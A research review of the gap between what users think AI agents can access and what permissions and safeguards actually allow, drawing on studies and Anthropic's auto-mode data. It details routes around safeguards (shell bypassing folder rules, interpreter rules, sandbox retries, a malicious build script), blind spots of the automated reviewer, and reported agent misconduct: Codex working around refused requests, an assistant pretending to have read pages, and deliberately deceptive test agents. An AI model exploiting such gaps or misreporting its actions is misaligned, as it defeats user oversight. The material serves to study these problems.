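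According to Anthropic's release notes, on 16 September 2026 it began making everything Cowork does available from any Claude conversation. Users can no longer assume that Cowork is the product that works on files and the chatbot is the one that answers questions. Staufer and colleagues had raised a similar concern about ChatGPT, arguing that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences when one chat box handles both simple questions and independent action on websites.

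By early December, Anthropic's help page on connectors, which give Claude access to services like Gmail, linked to instructions for making Claude ask before every use of a particular tool. These instructions seem to offer the guarantee that was missing in June, but they also suggest that "Needs approval" may still not provide it by itself.

The meaning of "Needs approval" also depends on the approval mode, which is set elsewhere in the app. Claude's users can approve actions manually, have a model review them or skip approvals. As Hartherz notes in *Claude*, a short guide for developers, a tool marked "Needs approval" counts as allowed in auto mode. The label can therefore mean that the user decides or that a model does.

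On company accounts, an employer can limit what a connector may do and, on some plans, set further limits for particular roles. Claude applies the stricter limit, so users who choose "Always allow" may still see prompts. Anthropic warns that administrators who test these limits from their own accounts may not see what other members see. Anyone measuring effective access in a company would therefore have to test it from an ordinary employee's account.

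Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's individual paid plans have run on the company's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, these tasks can reach the user's computer only while the desktop app is open, and only in folders the user has connected. Claude must also ask before permanently deleting files, whatever the approval mode. Tasks that users started on their own computers before that date still run there. The guide gives no steps for withdrawing a folder from one of them, so the problem with old tasks may remain.

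Defaults can also change. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start by default with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place. The program displays a notice the first time this happens, and people who had chosen a different starting mode mostly keep it. But a user who never changed the setting, and who had correctly learned that Claude Code asks before most edits, would now wrongly believe it still does unless they noticed the change.

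A connected service can also gain abilities, as Tom's Guide reports in *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. After that change, a user who had correctly believed that Claude could only draft emails would have underestimated what it could do, even though the user had done nothing differently.

No one seems to have repeated the full walkthrough on the current versions, including ChatGPT's remote browser. Some of the faults found in June may be gone, so the findings are best read as examples of how settings can mislead users.

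### Rules that cover only some of the routes

Some settings work exactly as described but apply to fewer of the agent's tools than a user would expect. For example, the folder rule on Ana's laptop covered the file tools but not the shell. Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards in six widely used coding harnesses and found that the defaults varied greatly.

When the model tries to open a file outside the project folder with a built-in tool, two of the six harnesses refuse and one allows it. Two others ask the user, and the last asks about reading but blocks writing. For shell commands, three harnesses provide a sandbox only if the user turns it on, and one has none. In these four, a user could see the file tool refuse to open a document and wrongly conclude that the agent cannot reach it. The other two use a sandbox by default, but if a command fails there, they may ask the user whether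 to run it again outside the sandbox. A user who agrees may think this only fixes an error, but it also removes a limit on what the command can reach.

Most of these harnesses also check shell commands against a list of patterns, in some cases with more than 100 default rules. The check examines the text of a command, which may not show which files the command will read or change. Permission prompts have the same weakness, since a user could understand the whole prompt and still not know what they were allowing. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine-looking build command that runs a malicious script from a component the project depends on, and the script reads the user's login credentials.

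Anthropic's guidance for Cowork describes similar limits. The setting that restricts Cowork's network access doesn't apply to web search, connectors or the tool that fetches web pages, although that tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. When Claude operates the screen directly, it asks permission for each application. But if it clicks a link that opens another application, that application opens even if the user hasn't permitted it.

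Mode names can mislead in the same way. Claude Code has a mode that displays "accept edits on", which sounds as if it covers only changes to the text of files. According to the documentation, it also lets Claude delete, move and copy files in the working folder without asking. In plan mode, Claude can still read files and run commands to explore, though a user might take "plan" to mean that nothing runs. Except in some sessions, it can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan.

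Zhang and Wang (2026) surveyed 18 commercial web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* and found a related problem. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the permissions that users selected while interacting with an agent were narrower than those that took effect in the system. Zhang and Wang also found that permissions were too coarse, and that options for revoking them were missing or deceptive. Ana, for example, might approve a request to read one letter from the school without realising that the assistant's connection still covered her whole mailbox.

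Users who learn what the agent in one browser can access may be wrong about the agent in another. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content, a rule called the same-origin policy. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that the agents differed widely in how they could interact with web content.

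### What products offer and what their makers disclose

Most agent products give users some control. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network addresses, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies.

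A system needed only one control of a given kind to count, so these numbers don't show how much of an agent's access the controls cover. The count of 14 systems with written policies is especially hard to interpret, because the category includes both formal rules and files of plain-language instructions, which have no more force than Ana's request in the chat.

Approval prompts can also change the boundaries that users set earlier. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* distinguishes "Allow this action", which covers one action, from "Always allow actions on this site", which lets Claude take many actions there without asking again. Wang, Li and Tian note that "always allow" clicks steadily widen an agent's access, and that products have no systematic way of narrowing it again. Users who remember the cautious settings they started with may be wrong a month later about what the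 agent can access, because they have since approved more.

Wang, Li and Tian also wrote that no production system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This is no longer true of Claude Code's default mode, where many actions run after only a model has reviewed them.

Users who want to check an agent's safeguards often can't find the information. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public documents and corrections from developers. For each agent, they looked for eight kinds of safety information, including guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The missing share was highest for agents that automate business processes (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

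They also found that only 9 of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Ten provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 provided no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that could run on their own had none.

A safeguard may exist even if its entry is missing. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and an undocumented sandbox may work well. A documented safeguard may also not work as described, so testers still need to check it. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety categories, yet Michael and Roesner found misleading permission settings in two other products from the same company.

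### How much of the gap the interface explains

One way to assign responsibility for a user's mistake about what an agent can access is to imagine someone who reads and believes exactly what the agent's screens display. The interface is responsible if this reader would make the same mistake, and the user is responsible otherwise.

In the scoring example, Ana missed five things her assistant could do. A perfect reader would also have missed its access to her passport scans and its ability to delete photos, because the settings page listed only the Household folder. That reader would have known that the assistant could see and change her husband's appointments, because the consent screen covered every calendar Ana could open. Sending without asking is harder to classify, because the consent screen included sending but nothing in the chat showed that her instruction to ask first was not enforced.

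The interface is therefore responsible for two or three of Ana's five errors. Weighted by harm, its share is 5 or 8 of the 11 points (45% or 73%). Ana is invented, so these figures don't estimate anything about real users. But a study could calculate the same share by recording what each screen displays, what the user believes, and the test results.

No one seems to have measured what share of users' errors about a deployed agent's access is caused by its interface. The share probably differs by the kind of access. Errors about connected accounts probably come more from forgetting than from the consent screens. For files that a shell can open, or permissions that a user thinks have ended, the interface probably causes most of the error, because reading the screens more carefully wouldn't correct it.

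The answer also depends on whether the perfect reader has read the documentation. Anthropic discloses the exceptions to Cowork's network setting and the file deletions that "accept edits" allows, so someone who had studied its guides would understand both settings. By that standard, more of the gap would be the user's fault, but the standard is unrealistic for ordinary users, since most Android users didn't even look at a permission list shown on their screen.

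## What people who use agents say they understand

Real users of agents read less than a perfect reader would, but they also learn from watching their agents work. Most research on them uses interviews and surveys, which record what people believe, or how well they think they understand, without testing the agents they use.

### A survey of software practitioners

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers software practitioners, who should know agents better than most people. Between June and August 2026, the researchers interviewed 18 practitioners, many of whom they knew through professional contacts. Fourteen used AI assistants daily, and 12 used Claude Code. The researchers then built a survey from the interview findings, shared it through industry contacts and social media, and received 115 usable responses. These volunteers may have had stronger views about permissions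 than other practitioners.

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behaved, 24.3% said they partly understood and 0.9% said they didn't understand at all. But 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 of the 115 respondents must have given both answers, because 84 claimed full understanding and 72 expressed doubt. These answers can be consistent, since someone may understand an agent well enough to know that its reports are unreliable. But people who learn what an agent has done mainly from its own reports can't be sure they fully understand its behavior if they doubt those reports.

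The interviewees were less confident, and almost half said they understood only partly or not at all. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly. Still, interviewees have to put their understanding into words, which can expose gaps that ticking a box doesn't.

Only 107 respondents answered the questions about permissions. The other eight said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission at all. Respondents could choose more than one of these answers:

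| How respondents said they handled permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, so the share of careful users seems to depend on how the question is worded. People may also overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues think that more than 33.6% have probably become less careful.

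Felt and colleagues could check what Android users said by watching them install an app, but nobody watched these practitioners at work. The survey paper cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Users could be clicking without looking, or they could be reading carefully and finding nearly every request harmless.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on riskier requests is a sensible way to use limited time, if the prompt shows which requests are risky and the user has some time to read it. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

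### A picture built from what is visible

Practitioners mostly learn what an agent does by looking at its work. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check the work. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but was still unsure what the coding program was doing in the background. A third couldn't tell what sub-agents (helpers that a main agent starts) were doing or what instructions they were following.

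People probably learn more from these habits about what an agent changes than about what it reads, because reviewing the files shows edits but not which files the agent read. Only 26.2% said they watched which files the agent read, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed.

Even a complete log would leave out files that the agent could open but never did. Each successful check might make a practitioner more confident that they understand the agent, even though it gives them no information about this unused access.

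Visible cues also shaped what 20 students believed about Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, when Seymour and colleagues watched them use it. The students most often pictured it as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to the truth. Copilot had shown messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked. But none of them asked Copilot what would happen to the data they gave it. One student realised that asking for halal restaurants could reveal their religion only when the interviewer raised privacy.

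### Limits that people think they have set

In the practitioners' survey, nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant agents read-only permissions than other kinds. However, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights.

People can refuse access only when an agent asks for it. Most of the coding harnesses described earlier don't sandbox shell commands by default, so an agent running under a practitioner's own login may already be able to read the passwords that the practitioner would "never" let it see. The survey didn't examine respondents' installations, so nobody knows how many were in this position.

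Interviewees also described agents doing more than they expected, but not all of these surprises came from false beliefs about access. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. That person may have known the agent could do this but not expected it to.

Another interviewee's experience with Codex is more relevant to the access gap. They were using a mode in which Codex was supposed to ask for permission, and they refused several requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another method. The interviewee had wanted to rule out a whole approach, but each refusal may have blocked only one action. They couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had tried to set. If it didn't, they had underestimated what the agent could do after a refusal.

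### Why a self-rating can't measure the access gap

A person who claims full understanding of an agent might be thinking about the quality of its code, how it chooses tools or which files it can open. Even a rating that covered only access would not show whether the person overestimated or underestimated it. In the earlier scoring example, Ana and Ben might both say they partly understood the assistant, although Ana mostly underestimated its access and Ben mostly overestimated it.

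People also can't lower their rating of their own understanding to account for something they have never heard of. A user who doesn't know that a shell can bypass a folder rule may feel certain about what the agent can open because the settings page is clear. Salerno and colleagues note that people usually overestimate how well they understand a topic. They also cite an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although the developers thought the tools had made them more productive.

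*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well users of coding agents understood their code, but not whether they understood what the agents could access. Students worked on websites with either a chatbot or a coding agent, then answered questions about their own code. Salerno and colleagues report that students with agents were initially better at completing the task but understood the code less well.

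The questions differed from student to student, and some asked which functions appeared in the student's code. The researchers compared the answer keys for those questions with the code, and 99% to 100% matched. Questions about access could also draw on each user's own installation. The answer key would be harder to produce, because researchers can't learn everything an agent can do by reading a file and would have to test it.

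### The closest thing to a scored test

No study yet seems to have compared what users believe a deployed agent can access with what tests show it can access. The nearest substitute is *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed conversations from a free chat service that ran on OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The service's public code showed that the models couldn't browse the web, run programs, open files or remember earlier conversations, so the researchers knew what the assistant could access without testing it.

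Language models searched 11,429 English-language conversations involving Python for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. People then reviewed the candidates and found at least one such request in 450 conversations. In 221 of these, the user expected the assistant to read a web page or other online resource. In 84, the user expected it to run code, in 8 to remember a previous conversation, and in 7 to do something on the user's computer, such as copying code to the clipboard.

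These 450 conversations make up about 4% of the total, but the share of users who overestimated the assistant could be higher or lower. Most users may never have needed the missing abilities, so their conversations wouldn't show whether they believed the assistant had them. Some of those who did ask may have been experimenting. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat the requests as a proxy for false beliefs. The method also can't detect underestimation, because the assistant had no hidden access for users to miss. Lin and colleagues' phone study couldn't detect overestimation, because every access they asked about was real.

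The assistant often failed to correct these mistakes. It explicitly said it couldn't do something in only about a quarter of the conversations about internet access. In some of the others, it replied as if it had read the page. In one conversation, it wrote a program for an online weather dataset using column names it had made up, and when the program failed, it told the user to check the data. A user who received a plausible summary of a page the assistant had never opened would have had good reason to keep believing it could browse.

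Many current agents can browse and run code, so the same requests would now often be reasonable. But an agent that misreports what it did can still mislead users who judge its access by what it says.

### Experienced users of web agents

*PrivWeb* interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate a screen or browser before designing a privacy tool. Fourteen were men, and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate. Despite their experience, many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. One said of the documentation, "I'm never going to read it". Others guessed that developers trained models on their data or kept it on cloud servers, but had no evidence for this.

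The researchers write that some participants "mistakenly believed" agents could collect company files stored on their laptops. This would overestimate the agents' access, but it is doubtful that all of these participants were wrong. The group had used several kinds of agent. Some, such as Operator, work in a remote browser and normally can't open files on the user's laptop, while others can control the user's own computer and may well be able to. Because the researchers didn't test the agents, they may have marked some correct beliefs as mistakes, as Felt and colleagues did at first with their question about phone cameras.

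At least one participant understood how one kind of access can lead to another. They pointed out that someone who gained control of a user's browser could get into an email account that logs in automatically and send messages from it.

Some participants took precautions that worked even if they didn't know exactly what an agent could reach. They used private browsing windows, ran agents in a sandbox, supplied made-up data or replaced names with codes. One typically used agents on a home computer to keep them physically separate. These precautions reduce the agent's effective access, so a user's false beliefs about their other files matter less.

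### People trying an agent for the first time

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reports a study of 31 people in the United States who had never used an agent, although 20 used other generative AI tools daily or almost daily. On a video call, each person thought aloud while attempting two tasks for 20 minutes each. The three possible tasks were planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants used either Operator, then OpenAI's browser agent, or Manus, a general-purpose agent with its own remote computer.

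Participants both overestimated and underestimated what the agent could do. Some expected Operator to make slides by itself, but it needed an outside website and repeatedly asked them to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. One participant took this as a request to make the slides themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Another had expected to supply the source material for a presentation and was surprised when the agent did the research itself.

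When Operator froze, it often gave no error message. Some participants blamed the websites, their own mistakes or their computer's security settings. Operator wasn't running on their computer, so the last explanation suggests that some people weren't sure where it was running. Anyone unsure of that could easily be wrong about which files it could open.

Most of these errors were about what the agent could accomplish, not what it could access. Participants also used agents that the researchers had set up for them, so few of their own files and accounts were involved. Signing in to their own Google accounts would have given the agent a logged-in session, but the study didn't measure what participants thought it could then reach. At least one participant was wary of signing in, saying, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information".

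### What OpenClaw users wrote about access

OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, and people choose much of its access when they set it up. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments mentioning OpenClaw from the end of January to late April 2026. They used a language model to select first-person accounts and label each one with what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent the account concerned and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts.

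About a tenth of these posts were mainly about what the agent could reach and who controlled that access. Writers got what they wanted in 44.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of all posts. When these writers described risk, they were mostly worried about the access they had given the agent, not harm they had suffered. They tended to see this access as something they set at installation. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another put OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files.

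This description of the risk comes from one researcher's reading of 20 excerpts, so it doesn't show how common the view is. The counts are of posts, and one person could have written many of them. People who discuss OpenClaw on Reddit are probably more interested in its configuration than most users are.

Choosing a separate machine can rule out whole classes of access, so users who see installation as the important moment are partly right. But an agent's access can grow afterwards. Ma and colleagues found that users who valued the agent's independence kept giving it more to work with, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Users who remember only their original choices could come to underestimate the agent's access, as with "always allow" clicks.

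Permission requests can also mislead users about their settings. One person who kept getting permission requests on their Mac Mini concluded that they had probably set something up incorrectly. The requests may have been working as intended, and changing the setup to stop them could have removed a useful limit.

### Experts and novices

No study has asked experts and novices the same questions about an agent's access. Salerno and colleagues couldn't compare the practitioners in their survey by seniority or tool. In separate studies, beginners were often confused about what the agent was doing and what it needed from them. Experienced users were more often unsure about activity they couldn't see, such as what sub-agents were doing or how their data was handled.

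Experience probably makes people's beliefs more accurate, but it can also make people less watchful. Besides the third of practitioners who had become less careful about permission requests, 31.8% supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. Reliable work is a good reason to trust an agent with similar tasks, but it is poor evidence of what the agent could access if something went wrong.

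Experts may also have more to get wrong. A beginner who tries Operator in a remote browser with no accounts connected gives it access to little personal data. A developer who runs a coding agent on a work laptop may have to understand shells, stored credentials and sandbox settings to know what the agent can access. The developer could understand agents much better in general and still have the larger access gap.

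### Which error is more common

Interviews and chat records show both overestimation and underestimation, but they don't show which is more common. Reports of underestimation are rarer, but these sources probably overrepresent overestimation because failed requests expose it, as in the chatbot records and the slide-making sessions.

Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought a chatbot's memory of them lasted only for a single conversation, and some started new chats to reset it. If a product carries memories over to new chats, a person who believes this may assume that a private detail is gone when the chatbot can still use it.

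*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) quotes an OpenClaw user who had connected the agent to the messaging services Discord and Telegram. The user said it then began sending messages on Discord and Instagram, "which I didn't give permission to". The quoted account doesn't explain how the agent reached Instagram. On Discord, the user may have granted permission to send messages without realising it when connecting the agent. The user discovered this access only because the agent used it, so someone with the same setup whose agent had never sent a message would have had nothing to report.

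## A test of whether people notice a dangerous request

Researchers can test whether users would stop an agent from doing something unwanted by planting a dangerous request and recording how they respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,053 people, as well as data on how Claude Code's users handle real requests.

### The planted command

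A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the automated reviewer that Claude Code uses in auto mode.

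The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked the same 137 commands. The reviewer also blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

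The testers added little as a second check because they rarely caught commands the reviewer missed. They blocked 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If either the testers or the reviewer could have stopped a command, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. The drop fits the habituation seen with browser warnings, though part of it could arise because people who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the approvals. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts when they started.

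The blocking rates would be more informative if we knew how often the testers refused harmless requests. Claude Code's real users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, their sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, would be about 0.8 overall but only 0.2 after 50 prompts, which is close to guessing.

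### What Claude Code's users approve

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests were probably harmless. The plan rejections show that users read some of what Claude shows them, but a user may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, without having noticed any danger.

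A survey of 203 developers also suggests that people check an agent's work more carefully than its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often respondents approved seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

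Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones. Still, indifference to security seems unlikely to explain the results.

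Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Zhong and colleagues found that some people turn off prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Of the 290 user reports they studied of agents mishandling files, 80 involved automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect on files clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval can also come from habit or a need to keep moving, so it doesn't necessarily mean users trust the agent more.

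People who approve every action may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Supervising this way could catch an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong program, but not a single command that sends a private file to a stranger.

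### Rules that allow any code

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. It considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent. The share of active users with a rule that amounts to permission to run any code is therefore about 48% if those percentages are of all active users, or about 24% if they are of users with standing rules.

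These rules may be the clearest sign of an access gap in Anthropic's data. A developer who gets tired of approving the same test script might allow all Python commands but still expect a prompt before Claude deletes a folder. In manual mode, Claude Code would show a prompt if Claude used the ordinary delete command, but not if it deleted the folder with a short Python script. Without a sandbox, the script could also read or send anything the developer's login can open.

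A rule is better evidence than a hurried click because it stays in a settings file and a tester can check what it allows. Far more people chose an interpreter rule than the rule that openly allows everything, so some of them probably thought the interpreter rule was narrower.

The data don't prove this, because they show what users allowed but not what they believed. A developer may know what Python can do and accept the risk for convenience, or may run Claude Code on a machine that holds nothing valuable. Others may have understood the rule when they created it and since forgotten it. Researchers could find out by asking each person with such a rule whether Claude could delete a folder outside the project without asking permission, and then testing whether it can on that person's installation.

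Auto mode ignores these broad rules, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the reviewer. But the rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. So a user who reads the file also needs to know the current mode to tell what will run without a check.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. The users had all agreed to let the company use their data, and its safety systems had flagged all the sessions for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

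These percentages don't show which mode causes less harm overall, because the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, about 6 of them with serious harm, and 300 auto mode sessions, about 7 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but slightly more serious harm overall.

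The users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode. If people chose manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The planted-command experiment avoids this problem because the testers and the reviewer judged the same commands.

### Not reading or not understanding

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome of that experiment because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The result may well be right, but Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands were unusually easy for the reviewer to catch. The reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for, so a command unrelated to the user's task is probably easy for it to block.

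The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. Some may have understood the command but assumed it couldn't do real damage in a test environment. Developers might be more careful on their own computers. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The experiment also can't show whether testers failed to read the command or read it without understanding it. Other research suggests that paying attention isn't enough to catch unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants' only task was to judge an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds per decision but still approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. They answered only 57%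 of the comprehension questions correctly. Many of the unsafe requests were harder to judge than Anthropic's, because they were harmful only in light of earlier steps that the prompt didn't show.

A follow-up could separate the explanations by asking questions immediately after the decision. Developers would work on copies of their own projects, and each would see one planted request at a random point. For half of them the request would be dangerous, and for the rest it would be unusual but harmless, to show how often people refuse anything unfamiliar. The session would then pause, and the developer would try to pick out the request from four similar ones. Next, they would see it again and explain what it would do and which files it could reach. The answers of those who approved the dangerous request would fall into four groups:

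| Picks out the request | Can explain it on a second look | Likely reason for approving it |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Didn't read it |
| No | No | Didn't read it, and reading might not have helped |
| Yes | No | Read it but misunderstood it |
| Yes | Yes | Understood it and accepted the risk, or thought the test was harmless |

The test would provide evidence of an access gap only from people who couldn't explain the request and were wrong about what the command could reach. A clearer prompt might help people who had read the request, but those who hadn't would probably benefit more from seeing fewer prompts.

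Each developer should see only one dangerous request, because those who noticed it would be on guard afterwards. The study would therefore need many participants, but Anthropic already had enough. If Anthropic had asked the 910 testers who approved the command these questions, it could have estimated the size of each group to within about 3 percentage points.

### Confidence and noticing

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they would notice a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). Each of 303 participants completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had secretly set up to deceive them. Beforehand, 75.3% were confident they could perceive risks in AI systems. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything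 unusual and, if so, what.

Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% said they noticed something or weren't sure, and 2.7% correctly identified the deception. Only 24% noticed the warning. In another group, which saw interrupting alerts when the agent produced something suspicious, 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% identified the deception. In the study's analysis of what predicts noticing, people with high confidence noticed a problem about as often as people with low confidence (8.0% against 8.9%).

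The contrast between 75.3% and 2.7% suggests more overconfidence than the study can support. The confidence question was about AI risks in general, but to be counted in the 2.7%, people had to correctly describe an unfamiliar kind of deception. Every task involved deception, so the study also can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent. Li and colleagues give two sizes for the group that saw only the general warning, 101 and 183, so the margin of error is unclear. These problems matter less for the finding that confidence didn't predict noticing, because it compares people who faced similar tasks.

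Participants who missed the deception often trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, and some said the alerts made them feel protected. Users of automated review could react the same way and assume it stops more than it does.

### The dispute over automated review

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions extended this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans, so the change also affects many people who don't write code.

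The main argument for automated review is that people do badly when they have to answer prompts all day. In the earlier example, Ana's assistant took 1,000 actions in a year, 2 of them harmful. If she were as inattentive as the testers, she would stop an average of 0.3 of the harmful ones, while a reviewer that blocked 89% would stop 1.8. Mistaken blocks would cause her little trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, it would wrongly block about four of Ana's actions a year, and Claude can often find another way to do the task after a block.

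The reviewer did somewhat worse on real mistakes than on planted commands. Of 52 cases where Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic wrote that the reviewer was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems. After the company improved the reviewer, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% on a set of artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped to test.

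Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because even a better model couldn't work out permission that the user never expressed. The reviewer's mistakes about consent support this argument. But they don't show that users should approve every action, since a tired user who knows what they want may still fail to notice that a command goes against it.

They also object that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it. Anthropic's design partly addresses this, because the checking model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker would usually hide instructions. But this means the checking model can't always trace where Claude got a detail, such as the name of a job it proposes to cancel.

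An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to manipulate Claude through hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about how well the reviewer works, because the models resist nearly all such attacks on their own. With permission checks turned off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

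The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than asking users for constant approval, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the planted commands. Willison wants more independent evidence and doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious program that looks like a normal step in software testing. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious harm, which would also make users' false beliefs about access matter less.

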